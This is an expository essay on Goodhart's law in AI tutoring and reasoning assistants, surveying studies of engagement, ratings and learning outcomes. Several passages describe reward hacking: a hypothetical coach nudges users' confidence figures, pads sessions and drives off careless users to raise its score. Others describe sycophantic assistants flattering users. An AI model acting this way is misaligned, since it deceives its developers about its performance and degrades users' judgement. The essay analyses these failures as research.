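# Goodhart's law in dialogue assistants meant to improve their users' reasoning

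## The gap between an assistant's score and the user's reasoning

A dialogue assistant is a computer system that converses with a person. Nearly all current ones run on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text comes before. Most people use an assistant to get something, such as an answer, a draft or working code. Some assistants are meant to make the user better at thinking, such as a tutoring program that asks a student to justify a step, or a tool that takes somebody through the evidence for a belief before they act on it.

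The people who build these assistants want to improve users' own reasoning, but they cannot observe it directly. They rely on proxies instead, such as how long users stay, how users rate the conversation, or how a grader marks the transcript. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people use it as a goal. If this holds for these assistants, a rising score alone does not show whether users' reasoning has improved.

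### How developers tune an assistant

Tuning is any process that changes an assistant to raise a score. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tunes ChatGPT. OpenAI published it after withdrawing an update that had made the assistant flatter its users and agree with them too readily. The developers start with a base model, which can continue a text but does not yet behave like an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people or by existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model then writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and the developers adjust the model to make responses like the high-rated ones more likely and responses like the low-rated ones less likely.

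Much depends on which reward signals developers use and how much weight they give each one. OpenAI's signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's published rules of behaviour, and whether users like it. The company concedes that each signal "has its quirks." A signal often comes from a reward model, a second model that developers train to predict how a person would rate a response, because people cannot rate every response. In that case the assistant learns from a predicted rating, and the rating is itself a proxy for something else.

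Developers can also change an assistant without training it. They can edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, and this can alter the assistant's behaviour within hours. They can also run an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. OpenAI runs such tests on a small number of users before a release and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between two responses shown side by side, and patterns of use. If the developer keeps the winning version, the test has tuned the assistant as well as measured it. For example, a team that writes thirty system prompts and releases whichever one held users longest has tuned its assistant on time spent.

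None of these procedures can easily optimize the user's reasoning directly. Reinforcement learning needs ratings for a great many responses, each soon after the model writes it. Better reasoning shows itself later, for instance in how the user handles a different problem next month without the assistant, so it doesn't appear in the transcript. And if a user ends a conversation with a careful argument, a reader of the transcript often can't tell whether the user could have built it alone or picked it up from the assistant two messages earlier. A later test without the assistant would tell the developers more, but it is slow, it costs money, and many users won't turn up for it. Developers are therefore under strong pressure to tune on something they can measure sooner. The same problem arises outside reasoning. OpenAI describes its own evaluation datasets, which test things like mathematics,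 coding and chat, as a proxy for how useful the model is to its users.

Engagement is one proxy that matters especially for an assistant meant to improve its users' reasoning. It means observable use: session length, number of turns, whether the user finishes, and whether the user comes back. These are easy to log but hard to interpret. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI plays down time spent and clicks as measures of success and says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also treats daily, weekly or monthly return visits as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. That may be reasonable for a general assistant, but return visits are weaker evidence for one that teaches a skill, because users have less reason to return once they have learned the skill and more reason if they have stopped thinking without help.

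Calibration is agreement between how confident people say they are and how often they are right. About 70% of the claims that a well-calibrated person holds at 70% confidence are true. An overconfident person might be right about only 60% of the claims she holds at 90%. Calibration is a property of a set of claims, because a single claim held at 70% will prove either true or false, and neither result shows that the 70% was wrong. It is attractive as a proxy because it can be scored against the facts, without relying on a grader's taste. But it only works for claims with checkable answers, and it covers only part of good reasoning.

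### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Goodhart's law began as a remark about monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation started to guide policy by monetary aggregates, which are different measures of the money in an economy. The British economist Charles Goodhart recalls in his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2025) that each country tended to pick the aggregate that had so far shown the most stable relationship with incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and property bust of those years would explain some of the breakdown, but Goodhart was struck that it seemed worst for the very aggregates the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, he proposed the rule that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of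 control.

Goodhart calls his law a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. His modesty is justified, because the law describes a tendency without specifying how much optimization a given measure can withstand or how far it will diverge from what it is meant to track. Both have to be determined case by case.

Goodhart's law can apply even when the original correlation was real. Steele (1999) stresses in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that a regularity can be genuine and still depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected. Suppose an ordinary assistant's logs show that, in conversations that nobody was trying to prolong, users who talked longer also reasoned better afterwards. The correlation could be real, because people who care about a question tend both to keep talking and to think about it. If developers then tune the assistant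 to lengthen conversations, it will learn ways to do so that are unrelated to how much the user cares.

The best-known wording comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, on the spread of audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her "target" is the number people aim at, so it corresponds to the proxy and not to what the designers ultimately want. Her version is catchier than Goodhart's, but it drops his hedge and so makes a stronger claim. Goodhart's is the safer guide because plenty of measures remain useful under some pressure.

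Campbell's law is closely related to Goodhart's law, and versions of it go back to 1969, before Goodhart's remark. The American psychologist Donald Campbell held that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it monitors. In one of his cases, a school experiment in Texarkana, outside contractors were paid to give disadvantaged children extra teaching, with fees based on each pupil's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the children the answers to items on the final test, so the test stopped measuring what the children knew and the teaching got worse. Campbell still thought achievement tests could be good indicators as long as teachers were teaching for general competence.

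People who set a goal can also become lenient about how it is met. Goodhart notes that authorities often want to show that they have hit their targets, and may overlook manipulation of the result by those they regulate. A development team whose assistant's score is rising is in much the same position.

Goodhart has since applied his law to machine learning. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) imagine a statistician who fits a prediction formula to clean historical data and then publishes it. The next group of people can alter their own data, at some cost, to get a more favourable prediction, as a borrower might to improve a credit score. They put more effort into items with more weight in the formula. If the cost of altering an item grows with the square of the alteration, doubling the item's weight doubles the alteration and quadruples the amount by which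 it inflates the prediction. A statistician who knows these costs can predict the manipulation and correct the formula for it. Developers who tune an assistant rarely know beforehand how easy each way of raising the score is, and they usually learn of a trick only once it has appeared.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, complain that writers conflate several distinct failures under the name "Goodhart's law". Their own description includes both cases where further optimization stops helping and cases where it does harm.

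### Specification gaming

The borrowers in that model cheat on purpose, but tuning can produce the same result without anyone cheating. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that meets the letter of an objective without bringing about what its designers intended. They compare it to a student who copies another student's homework to get the right answers and learns nothing. In reinforcement learning, this behaviour is usually called reward hacking.

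A well-known case comes from the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, which OpenAI trained a program to play by reinforcement learning, with the game's score as the reward. Human players understand the aim as finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the racing well enough. The program found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and hit targets, and it scored highly without having to finish the race. It had no concept of a race, and training made circling more likely because circling earned more points.

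### A reasoning coach and its score

The same thing can happen in a conversation, where it is harder to spot than a boat going in circles. Imagine an assistant called the reasoning coach. It begins by asking the user for a claim and a confidence. The user writes that the town's new tram line will open by June, and gives this 90%. The coach asks what the user is relying on, how often similar projects have opened on time, and what news would change the user's mind. Then it asks for the confidence again. The user now says 65%, and the system records the revised figure. After June it also records whether the trams are running. (To get results sooner, the developers could use claims whose answers they already know and the user does not.)

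The developers want users to reason better. They have a log of users' confidences, the outcomes and the minutes spent with the coach, so they build a score from it. The score rises when revised confidences match the facts more closely across all users, and when users spend more time with the coach. Including time is reasonable, because a coach that users abandon after one question doesn't help them. The developers then tune the coach on this score by training it, editing its system prompt and keeping whichever version wins each A/B test. After three months the score has risen a good deal. Users may be reasoning better, the coach may be exploiting the measurement, or the coach may have changed its users or the mix of people who use it.

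If users do reason better, the effect should outlast the conversation. For example, if the tram enthusiast later came across a claim about a new hospital wing and had no assistant to ask, he or she would look up how long the last few wings took before estimating how long this one will take.

The coach can raise its score by exploiting the measurement, without improving the user's reasoning. It might nudge people towards claims on which almost anyone would be well calibrated. It might mention that 65% sounds about right, so that the user types 65% and the log records the model's calibration as the user's. It could raise the time component by asking one more question before the end, whether or not the question is useful. If the developers had rewarded the improvement from the first confidence to the revised one, the coach could gain by hurrying people through the opening question, so that the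 first figure was careless and easy to improve on. Campbell reported rumours that staff in American schools did something similar, giving the initial test in a way that kept marks low and made the later gains look large.

A coach that changes its users' habits has a more lasting effect, and possibly a worse one. People who get used to letting the coach do the hard part of a judgement may give excellent estimates with its help but poorer ones without it. Others may learn that a middling estimate ends the questions sooner, and start giving middling estimates for everything.

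The score can improve because the mix of users shifts, without any individual changing. Campbell's examples included employment offices that rated staff by how many people they placed in jobs. The staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected those who most needed help, a practice known as creaming. Suppose a hundred users of the coach each bring one claim and hold it at 90% confidence. Fifty are careful, and 45 of their claims are true, while the other fifty are careless, and 25 of theirs are true. In total, 70% of the claims are true, 20 points below the stated confidence. Now a new version of the coach asks its questions in a way that bores the careless users, and forty of them quit before the final question, half with true claims and half with false ones. Of the sixty claims left in the log, 50 are true, or 83%. The gap has shrunk from 20 points to about 7, although every remaining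 user still says 90%. If the developers count only completed sessions, the average time spent may well have risen too, because the impatient users have left.

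## Defining better reasoning and measuring it without the assistant

The reasoning coach's developers have to decide what counts as better reasoning before they can tell whether the coach works. The phrase can mean at least six things, and an assistant may improve one while leaving another unchanged or making it worse.

### What better reasoning can mean

The simplest definition of better reasoning is that people who use the coach end up right about more things. Developers can measure this by asking users questions with known answers and counting how many they get right. But many of the questions people want help with, such as whether to change jobs, have no answer key, and others take years to settle. A person can also acquire a true belief by copying it, without reasoning at all.

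Better-matched confidence means better calibration. An overconfident person could improve her calibration just by lowering her confidence, without learning any new facts. To measure calibration, developers need many claims with a stated probability for each, and they have to wait for the outcomes.

A user's justification is sounder when their reasons better support the conclusion. Developers can ask people to write the case for a claim without the assistant's help. They can then pay trained graders to mark the answers without knowing who had previously used the assistant. This method is slow and expensive, and graders may still reward fluent prose or conclusions they agree with.

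Good reasoners also adjust their beliefs about as much as counter-evidence warrants. Suppose a user gives the tram line a 50% chance of opening late, then learns that the contractor has asked for more money. If contractors do this twice as often before late openings as before punctual ones, the odds of a late opening go from 1:1 to 2:1, and the user should move to about 67%. A tester who knows the strength of the evidence can compare that figure with the user's. People seldom know how strong evidence is outside a test, so such problems tend to be artificial. A simpler measure, which records only whether users changed their minds, would give high scores to gullible users.

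Transfer means using a way of reasoning on a new kind of problem, as when the tram enthusiast looks up past delays before judging a hospital wing. Testing transfer requires problems that share a structure with the practised ones but differ in subject. Someone has to write those problems and decide how much the subjects should differ. The effects are also likely to be smaller than on familiar material, so the test needs more people.

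Finally, a user may learn to reason well without the assistant. Developers can measure this by switching the assistant off and comparing its users with similar people who never had it, but they have to recruit that comparison group.

These aims can conflict. Suppose Ana and Ben each judge twenty claims about local building projects, with an assistant that is right about 80% of such claims. Ana accepts its verdict every time and gets 16 right. Ben has it question him, then decides for himself, and gets 13. A month later they judge twenty new claims alone. Ben gets 14, while Ana, who has had no practice, gets 10, which is no better than chance. A developer will get more users like Ana by tuning the assistant to improve beliefs during the session, and more like Ben by tuning it to improve unaided performance.

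Neither developer is obviously wrong. If Ana will always have the assistant and it stays reliable, her method gives her more true beliefs for less effort. It fails her when the assistant is unavailable, or when it is wrong and she can't tell. A team therefore has to choose which kind of improvement it wants before it looks at any scores, or it will be tempted to choose whichever kind had the score that went up.

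### Testing later, without the assistant

An unassisted delayed test is one that users take later, without the assistant, on material they did not practise with it. Each condition rules out another explanation for a good result. Without the assistant, users have to produce the answers themselves. After a delay, they will have forgotten some of what they merely held in mind during the conversation. On new material, memorized answers don't help. If the developers also randomly assign people to the assistant or an alternative, and follow up those who quit, they can rule out a change in the mix of users. If the assistant's users still do better, the most likely explanation is that they have become better at the task, which is a stronger claim than any score from inside the conversation can support.

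The test is still a proxy, since it covers only the skills its designers thought to include. Developers who repeatedly tuned against it would eventually repeat the mistake of the Texarkana contractors, though slowly, because each round takes weeks.

A measure of learning can look sound during practice but fail to match results on a later test. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with more than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee on a mathematics practice platform. Students chosen at random worked under a mastery rule, which required three correct answers in a row before they could move on, while the others could move on more freely. Independently of this, half of the students had an AI tutor and half saw only worked solutions after a mistake. Among students without the AI tutor, the rule raised the share who reached three in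 a row on the first exercise by 28.7 percentage points. On a test about a week later, the rule by itself had no detectable effect.

The mastery rule produced many more runs of correct answers, which look like mastery, but no more lasting knowledge. Some students may have guessed at similar questions until they got a streak, though the experiment can't separate this from other explanations. Among students under the rule, those who had the AI tutor scored about three percentage points higher on the delayed question that matched their first exercise. This difference was at the edge of statistical significance and weakly suggests better retention. They did no better on the corresponding question from a topic they had not practised, so there was no sign of transfer.

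### An evidence ladder and an audit of 88 studies

Tests of this kind are rare. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, October 2026) surveys research on conversational tutors built on large language models and sorts 88 studies on a five-level ladder by the strongest claim about learners that each study can directly support. The table gives the number of studies at each level, with an invented example for the reasoning coach.

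| Level | Strongest evidence | Example for the reasoning coach | Studies that stop here | Studies at this level or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | A component or response works | The coach notices that the user has ignored past delays | 12 | 88 (100%) |
| E2 | The teaching is of good quality | Graders approve of the coach's questions | 49 | 76 (86.4%) |
| E3 | The task or interaction goes better | The user revises an estimate during the conversation | 17 | 27 (30.7%) |
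| E4 | Real people learn | Users' scores rise on a test afterwards | 9 | 10 (11.4%) |
| E5 | Learning transfers or lasts | Users do better a month later, or on hospital wings | 1 | 1 (1.1%) |

86.4% of the studies have at least some evidence that the teaching is good, and 11.4% measure human learning. Only the experiment by Oreopoulos and colleagues reaches the top level.

Many of the 88 papers were not meant to show that anyone learned. They present a model of what a student knows, a simulated student or a method for grading tutors' replies, so these figures do not show that about nine tutors in ten fail to teach. Adak and colleagues therefore also give narrower comparisons. Of the 62 studies with an explicit teaching strategy, 10 (16.1%) measure human learning. The same 10 make up 29.4% of the 34 studies that report some result for the learner or the task.

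The 11.4% figure is also not a success rate, because a study's level depends on what the researchers measured, not on what they found. At least one of the ten found no learning advantage. The 88 studies are not a random sample of the field either. The surveyors coded doubtful cases as lacking the feature, and their set omits a prominent trial by Bastani and colleagues. The audit does show that direct evidence of lasting learning is scarce, even among studies that measure more than the quality of the tutor's replies.

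The available evidence gives developers little reason to infer learning from replies that look like good teaching. In *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) graded 14,637 replies to students on a university AI course by how much of the work each reply did for the student. The assistant had no instructions about teaching, and more than 95% of its replies either explained an approach or solved the task. Knowing the average amount of help each student received let the researchers predict only one or two percentage points more of the variation in unassisted exam scores, and none of these gains was statistically significant. The study can't rule out that the amount of help matters, because nearly every reply gave a lot of it, leaving few sparing replies to compare, and the help wasn't assigned at random.

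*Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students* compared a custom assistant with traditional preparation in a small crossover trial. Faculty marked the students' written work on a 12-point rubric, and the average was 10.3 with the assistant and 9.4 without it, a clear difference. On a later two-point retention test, the averages were 1.7 and 1.5, a difference just short of statistical significance. That test is too coarse to show whether the advantage lasted, but a developer relying on the rubric marks would have been much more confident than the retention scores justify.

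### Trials that measured human learning

An assistant can raise students' scores while they have it and lower them afterwards. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, found this in a study of two mathematics tutors built on OpenAI's GPT-4, with nearly a thousand high-school students. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the researchers assigned whole classes at a school in Turkey to one of three conditions. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on set problems, and then they took an exam without books, laptops or AI.

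During practice, some classes had only their notes and textbook. Others had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The rest had GPT Tutor, whose prompt included the correct solution, common student mistakes, and an instruction to give hints without giving away the answer.

Students without AI averaged 0.28 out of 1 on the practice problems. GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. On the exam, compared with students who had practised without AI, those who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower and those who had used GPT Tutor scored about the same. A developer relying on practice scores would therefore have overestimated how much both versions helped students learn.

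An end-of-session survey would have been a poor substitute for the exam. Students who had used GPT Base did not realize they had learned less, and those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam when they had not.

Bastani and colleagues think the harm more likely came from students using GPT Base as a crutch than from its wrong answers, in which case a more accurate model would not remove the problem. The most common message students sent was "What is the answer?" When the researchers asked GPT Base for answers, it gave the correct one only about half the time. Where it made more errors of logic, its users' practice scores fell sharply, but their scores on the matching exam question showed no clear further loss.

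The exam came at the end of the same session, and each question closely resembled a practice problem. It therefore tested unassisted performance with no delay and little transfer, and it leaves open whether the 17% deficit would have persisted.

A trial of a more demanding tutor found neither harm nor benefit compared with plain reading. *Ruffle&Riley* (Schmucker, Xia and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which the learner explains a lesson to Ruffle, a simulated student, with help from Riley, a simulated professor. In the second of the paper's two online studies, adults either read a 640-word biology lesson or worked through it with the two characters. After excluding people who failed attention checks or might have looked up answers, the researchers compared 38 readers with 34 users of the system. On a six-question test meant to probe understanding, the readers improved by 2.16 points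 and the system's users by 1.94, which was not a significant difference. The readers took 5.5 minutes on average, and the system's users took 20.8.

Time spent would have been a bad proxy here, even though it looked like a good one in the system's own logs. Among people who used Ruffle and Riley, those who spent longer also gained more, with a correlation of 0.39, so a team that saw only those logs might have tried to lengthen the sessions. But the conversation took nearly four times as long as reading and produced no additional gain that the test could detect. Users also did not rate their engagement significantly higher than readers did. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest benefit, and it had no delayed test on which one might have appeared.

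The strongest positive result comes from a much longer trial. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, ran a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools. All students had the same lessons and the same AI tutor, which held back answers until they had made a real effort. Half worked through a fixed sequence of problems from easy to hard. For the other half, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem. It used signals such as the number of serious attempts and the quality of a student's conversations with the tutor to estimate what the student had mastered. It then simulated possible problem sequences and picked the one with the best predicted performance.

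At the end, students sat a written exam in person with no digital devices. Among the 770 students in the analysis, those with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of that size would move a median student to about the 56th percentile. Chung and colleagues write that, by some estimates, it equals as much as six to nine months of schooling, but that conversion depends heavily on how fast students are assumed to learn in an ordinary year. Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, while students with some Python experience gained almost nothing.

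This is good evidence for choosing problems adaptively, but it provides little evidence about whether the chatbot helped, because every student had access to it. The trial also complicates the case against engagement. Students with the adaptive sequence spent more time on the platform and made more attempts, though they completed about the same number of problems, and statistically this extra engagement accounted for almost all of the gain. The researchers did not assign engagement at random, so they do not claim it caused the gain. Even if it did, the algorithm chose problems to improve predicted performance, and one that chose them to prolong sessions might have produced the extra time without the learning.

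Other trials also suggest that how students use their time matters more than the amount. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), a Socratic tutor stepped in after each mistake and asked questions to guide the student to the right answer. It improved learning on the practised skills, although students spent nearly twice as long practising. Adding explanations tailored to each student's errors made no detectable difference. In *One Click Away* (2026), Oreopoulos and Low studied Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the online school Khan Academy, over two years. Nearly every student tried it, but the median student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. The learning gains resembled those from Khan Academy practice without AI. Developers therefore have a reason to record engagement, even if they should not aim for it.

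### Whether designers may decide what good reasoning is

Anyone who runs such a test decides what counts as good reasoning for other people, and a critic may object that designers have no standing to do so. The user who asked about a tram line may resent an assistant that replies with questions because its makers think the effort is good for her. People also disagree about what good reasoning is. Some defer to a religious or professional authority where a developer would want them to weigh the arguments, and using a rubric that lowers their score for this builds the developer's outlook into the product.

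The objection is strongest against measures that depend on a grader's judgement, such as marks for justification. It also applies to independence, since Ana may have good reasons to leave her judgements about building projects to the assistant permanently, much as most people leave long division to calculators.

Letting users choose the goal answers much of this objection. The coach could ask at the start whether someone wants a quick answer or practice at working it out, and the developers could judge the coach by the goal that person picked. A student with an exam coming up might choose practice, while a manager who needs an estimate by Friday might choose the quick answer. But users can't be the only judges of whether they reached their goal, since the students in Bastani and colleagues' trial misjudged this. Users' choices also depend on how the coach words the question, and a coach tuned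 to keep people coming back might learn to make the quick answer sound like the sensible option.

Developers can also tie their measures to outcomes that anyone can check, such as whether the trams ran in June. These outcomes don't depend on the developers' philosophy, and a user who is right less often than her stated confidence implies has fallen short of a standard she set herself. Such measures leave developers less discretion, though they still choose which claims to score. The measures don't help with moral and personal questions, and an assistant scored only on checkable claims could learn to steer people away from those questions.

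Refusing to define good reasoning would not make an assistant neutral. A team that tunes on session length or thumbs-up clicks still decides what its assistant will encourage, but without asking whether that is good for anyone's thinking. Developers would do better to tell users which definition they have chosen and let them opt out of it.

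## Choosing among engagement, user ratings and automatic judges

The developers of the reasoning coach now have a definition of better reasoning, but they still need a score they can compute every day. An unassisted delayed test is too slow for choosing among this week's five prompts, and calibration scores cover only claims with checkable answers. The other candidates are engagement logs, user ratings, and grades from an LLM judge, a language model that evaluates conversations, often against a written rubric.

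Before tuning an assistant on engagement, user ratings or an automatic judge's scores, developers need to know how closely each measure tracks how well users reason in ordinary use. A measure that tracks reasoning only loosely at that stage is unlikely to track it better once the assistant is tuned on it.

### Predicting satisfaction from the dialogue

The problem is older than large language models. In the 1990s Marilyn Walker and colleagues proposed PARADISE, a framework for evaluating spoken dialogue systems such as telephone timetable services. Researchers ask users how satisfied they were with a sample of dialogues, then fit a linear regression that predicts satisfaction from task success and the user's effort, measured for instance by the number of turns. They can then use the fitted weights to estimate satisfaction for dialogues that nobody rated.

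Meng, Yue and Glass (2020), in *Predicting User Engagement Status for Online Evaluation of Intelligent Assistants*, kept the split between success and efficiency but objected to measuring efficiency by the number of turns, because a restaurant enquiry naturally takes several. They label each user message by whether the system then fulfils the request, needs more information, misunderstands so that the user has to rephrase, or fails so that the user gives up. Their score for a session is the average of the share of tasks that succeed and an efficiency score, which falls when users have to rephrase and when a task runs past a set number of messages.

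This works well for errands but badly for teaching. Suppose the limit is three messages. A user asks the coach how likely the tram line is to open by June, gets a figure at once, and leaves. That session scores 1, the maximum. Another user answers the coach's questions over six messages and works out a good estimate. The task still succeeds, but the three extra messages cut efficiency to a quarter, so the session scores 0.625. Developers who tuned the coach on this score would push it towards simply giving users answers.

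Another limitation of PARADISE for a reasoning coach is that it was built to predict user satisfaction, so even a perfect fit would only predict one proxy for better reasoning from others.

### Engagement

People who build chatbots for open-ended conversation, by contrast, have treated more turns as a sign of success. The Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for such chatbots, calculated engagement from the number of turns and the total duration. *Predictive Engagement* (Ghazarian, Weischedel and colleagues, 2020) points out that a conversation may be long only because the two sides had trouble understanding each other. Twenty minutes in the coach's log could also reflect careful thought or a browser tab left open.

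Ghazarian and colleagues had people rate single replies instead. Their 49 raters agreed closely about which of 297 replies were engaging. Across 50 conversations, the average rating of the replies correlated at 0.85 with the engagement score for the whole conversation. Developers can therefore score engagement before a conversation ends, which makes engagement convenient to train on. But close agreement among raters only shows that they recognize the same quality, and an engaging reply may still do the user's thinking for them.

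Engagement is still worth recording, because an assistant can't help people who don't use it. Most students with Khanmigo seldom messaged it when they made mistakes, so even an excellent tutor would have had few chances to help. Developers can also use engagement data to find where users leave. If a coach loses half its users at the second question, it needs fixing even if it is good in other ways.

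Some measures of effort also correlate with learning. In the Taipei trial, the students who learned more had made more attempts at the problems. Huang and Hong, in *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, watched fifteen people check ChatGPT's answers, and those who gathered information more deeply judged the answers more precisely. Fifteen people is too small a sample to establish much, and careful people may do both. Still, people probably can't get better at weighing evidence without putting some effort into it.

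The case for measuring effort is much stronger than the case for measuring time or return visits, and combining all three into one engagement score hides that difference. Time spent measures exposure, and adults who spent extra time with Ruffle and Riley gained no detectable advantage over plain reading.

Return visits show that a user wanted something again. Suppose two people each come back to the coach ten times in a month. One brings a harder claim each time and has usually looked up the record of similar projects before the coach asks. The other pastes in a claim and asks for a number. Their visit logs are identical, although the first person is learning and the second may be getting worse. To tell them apart, the developers would have to look at what each person does during the visits.

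Cognitive effort is the work the user does, such as giving reasons, attempting a problem or checking a source. It is the kind of engagement closest to the target, but it is hard to log, and counting words is the obvious shortcut. *Vocal vs. typed responses in AI-Moderated Interviews* (Valli, 2026) compared spoken and typed answers in 252 interviews conducted by an AI system. The spoken answers contained 236% more words but only 28% more themes. A team that measured effort in words could therefore more than triple its score by letting users speak instead of type. A count of distinct reasons would be harder to inflate, but somebody would have to decide what qualifies as a reason.

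Completion, another common measure, can reward the wrong behaviour. In *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always decline. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. With AI available, people almost stopped declining. They answered more questions, but they were right about a third as often as people without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. Measures of completion and user confidence would therefore have risen while accuracy fell. Because the advice was wrong by design, the experiments don't show how often this happens with a normal assistant. Even so, they show that developers of a reasoning coach should count "I don't know" as a legitimate answer, and sometimes the best one.

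Engagement also depends on who the users are. In *It's Not How They Talk, It's Who They Are*, Xuan, Salminen and colleagues (2026) followed 96 students with no previous AI experience through a ten-week course with an educational chatbot. The mode of interaction made no significant difference to how much the students engaged, and their learning style predicted engagement better. If the coach's heavy users reason well, the coach may have contributed little to that.

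### User ratings

A rating records how a person felt about a response or a conversation, usually within seconds of reading it. Ratings can reveal faults that don't show up in a log, because users know whether the coach misread their claim, asked the same thing twice or was condescending. Users are less able to judge whether their reasoning improved, partly because spotting a weak argument takes much the same skill as avoiding one.

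Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments on sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice). In the first, 804 people imagined themselves as the narrator of a dispute from a Reddit forum whose members vote on who was at fault. The voters had blamed the narrator. Participants then read an AI response that either endorsed the narrator's actions or sided with the voters. In the second, 800 people discussed a past conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a live assistant, which the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or not.

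On seven-point scales, the sycophantic responses strengthened people's belief that they had been in the right, by about two points in the first experiment and one point in the second. They lowered people's willingness to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship by about 1.5 and 0.5 points. Yet participants rated the sycophantic responses 9% higher in quality in both experiments. They trusted the sycophantic assistant more and were more willing to use it again. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When AI Agrees Too Easily, It May Be Changing How We Think*, the later published study, with more than 2,400 participants, found the same preferences.

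A 9% difference is enough to decide an A/B test. Judging by the spread of ratings in the live experiment, a test with about 150 users per version would have an 80% chance of detecting it, and a developer who kept the winner would release the sycophantic version. That version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. Cheng and colleagues gave eleven such models 2,000 posts whose authors had been judged at fault by Reddit voters, and on average the models told the author they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

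The first experiment is better evidence that sycophancy damages judgement, because the voters supply an outside verdict. Nobody knows who was at fault in the conflicts that people brought to the second experiment, and some people who became surer may have been right. But Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic assistant was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Users heard less of the case against themselves and became more certain, which is poor reasoning even for someone who is right. Both experiments measured people's views straight after the exchange, so neither shows how long the effect lasts.

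Which chatbot comes out best can depend on the question developers ask. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment that Braden Hall and William Hart published the same year in *Computers in Human Behavior*. Each of the 438 participants chose a relationship problem of their own and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated the participant's view, one challenged it, and one was a popular model with its default behaviour.

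People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed talking to it more and were more eager to use it again. People who had the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer replies that developed their thoughts further. The default chatbot had similar effects to the validating one. If the coach's developers asked users "Did you enjoy this?", they would probably end up with a validating coach, whereas asking "Did you learn anything?" would favour a challenging one.

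The second question suits a reasoning coach better, but the answer is still a rating. Hall and Hart measured whether people felt they had learned, after one conversation on one kind of topic. The students in Bastani and colleagues' trial felt they had learned when they had not. The longer replies are ambiguous too, because people have to write more to defend a view that a chatbot disputes, whether or not they reconsider it.

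*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined ordinary use of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, whereas these experiments put people in situations that researchers had arranged. The researchers used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations for "disempowerment potential". A conversation has this potential if it could leave the user with false beliefs about reality, or if the user hands over moral judgements or value-laden decisions to the assistant. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, the potential to distort a user's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

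In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those that the researchers flagged for moderate or severe disempowerment potential received thumbs-up ratings at an above-baseline rate. This held for all three forms, so the ratings did not alert developers to the problem. Some of the flagged behaviour would also have looked good in an engagement log. In one pattern, Claude wrote ready-to-send romantic messages through 50 to 100 or more exchanges per conversation, and users kept returning for the next message.

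This evidence is observational. Few people click a thumb rating, those who do may be unusual, and a user who wants to hand over a decision may be content with the result for good reasons. The researchers also mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. They don't count the loss of a skill as disempowering unless the person needs it to see the world accurately or act on their values. Their figures might therefore miss a user whose unaided estimates got worse while the assistant's stayed accurate, which matters for a reasoning coach.

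Ratings of trust have a similar weakness. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports on a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people were more likely to trust a chatbot the more conversational it was, even when its information was badly wrong. Developers could therefore raise trust by making an assistant more conversational without making it more accurate. For a reasoning coach, a rise in trust is an improvement only if the coach has become more reliable by about as much.

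### LLM judges

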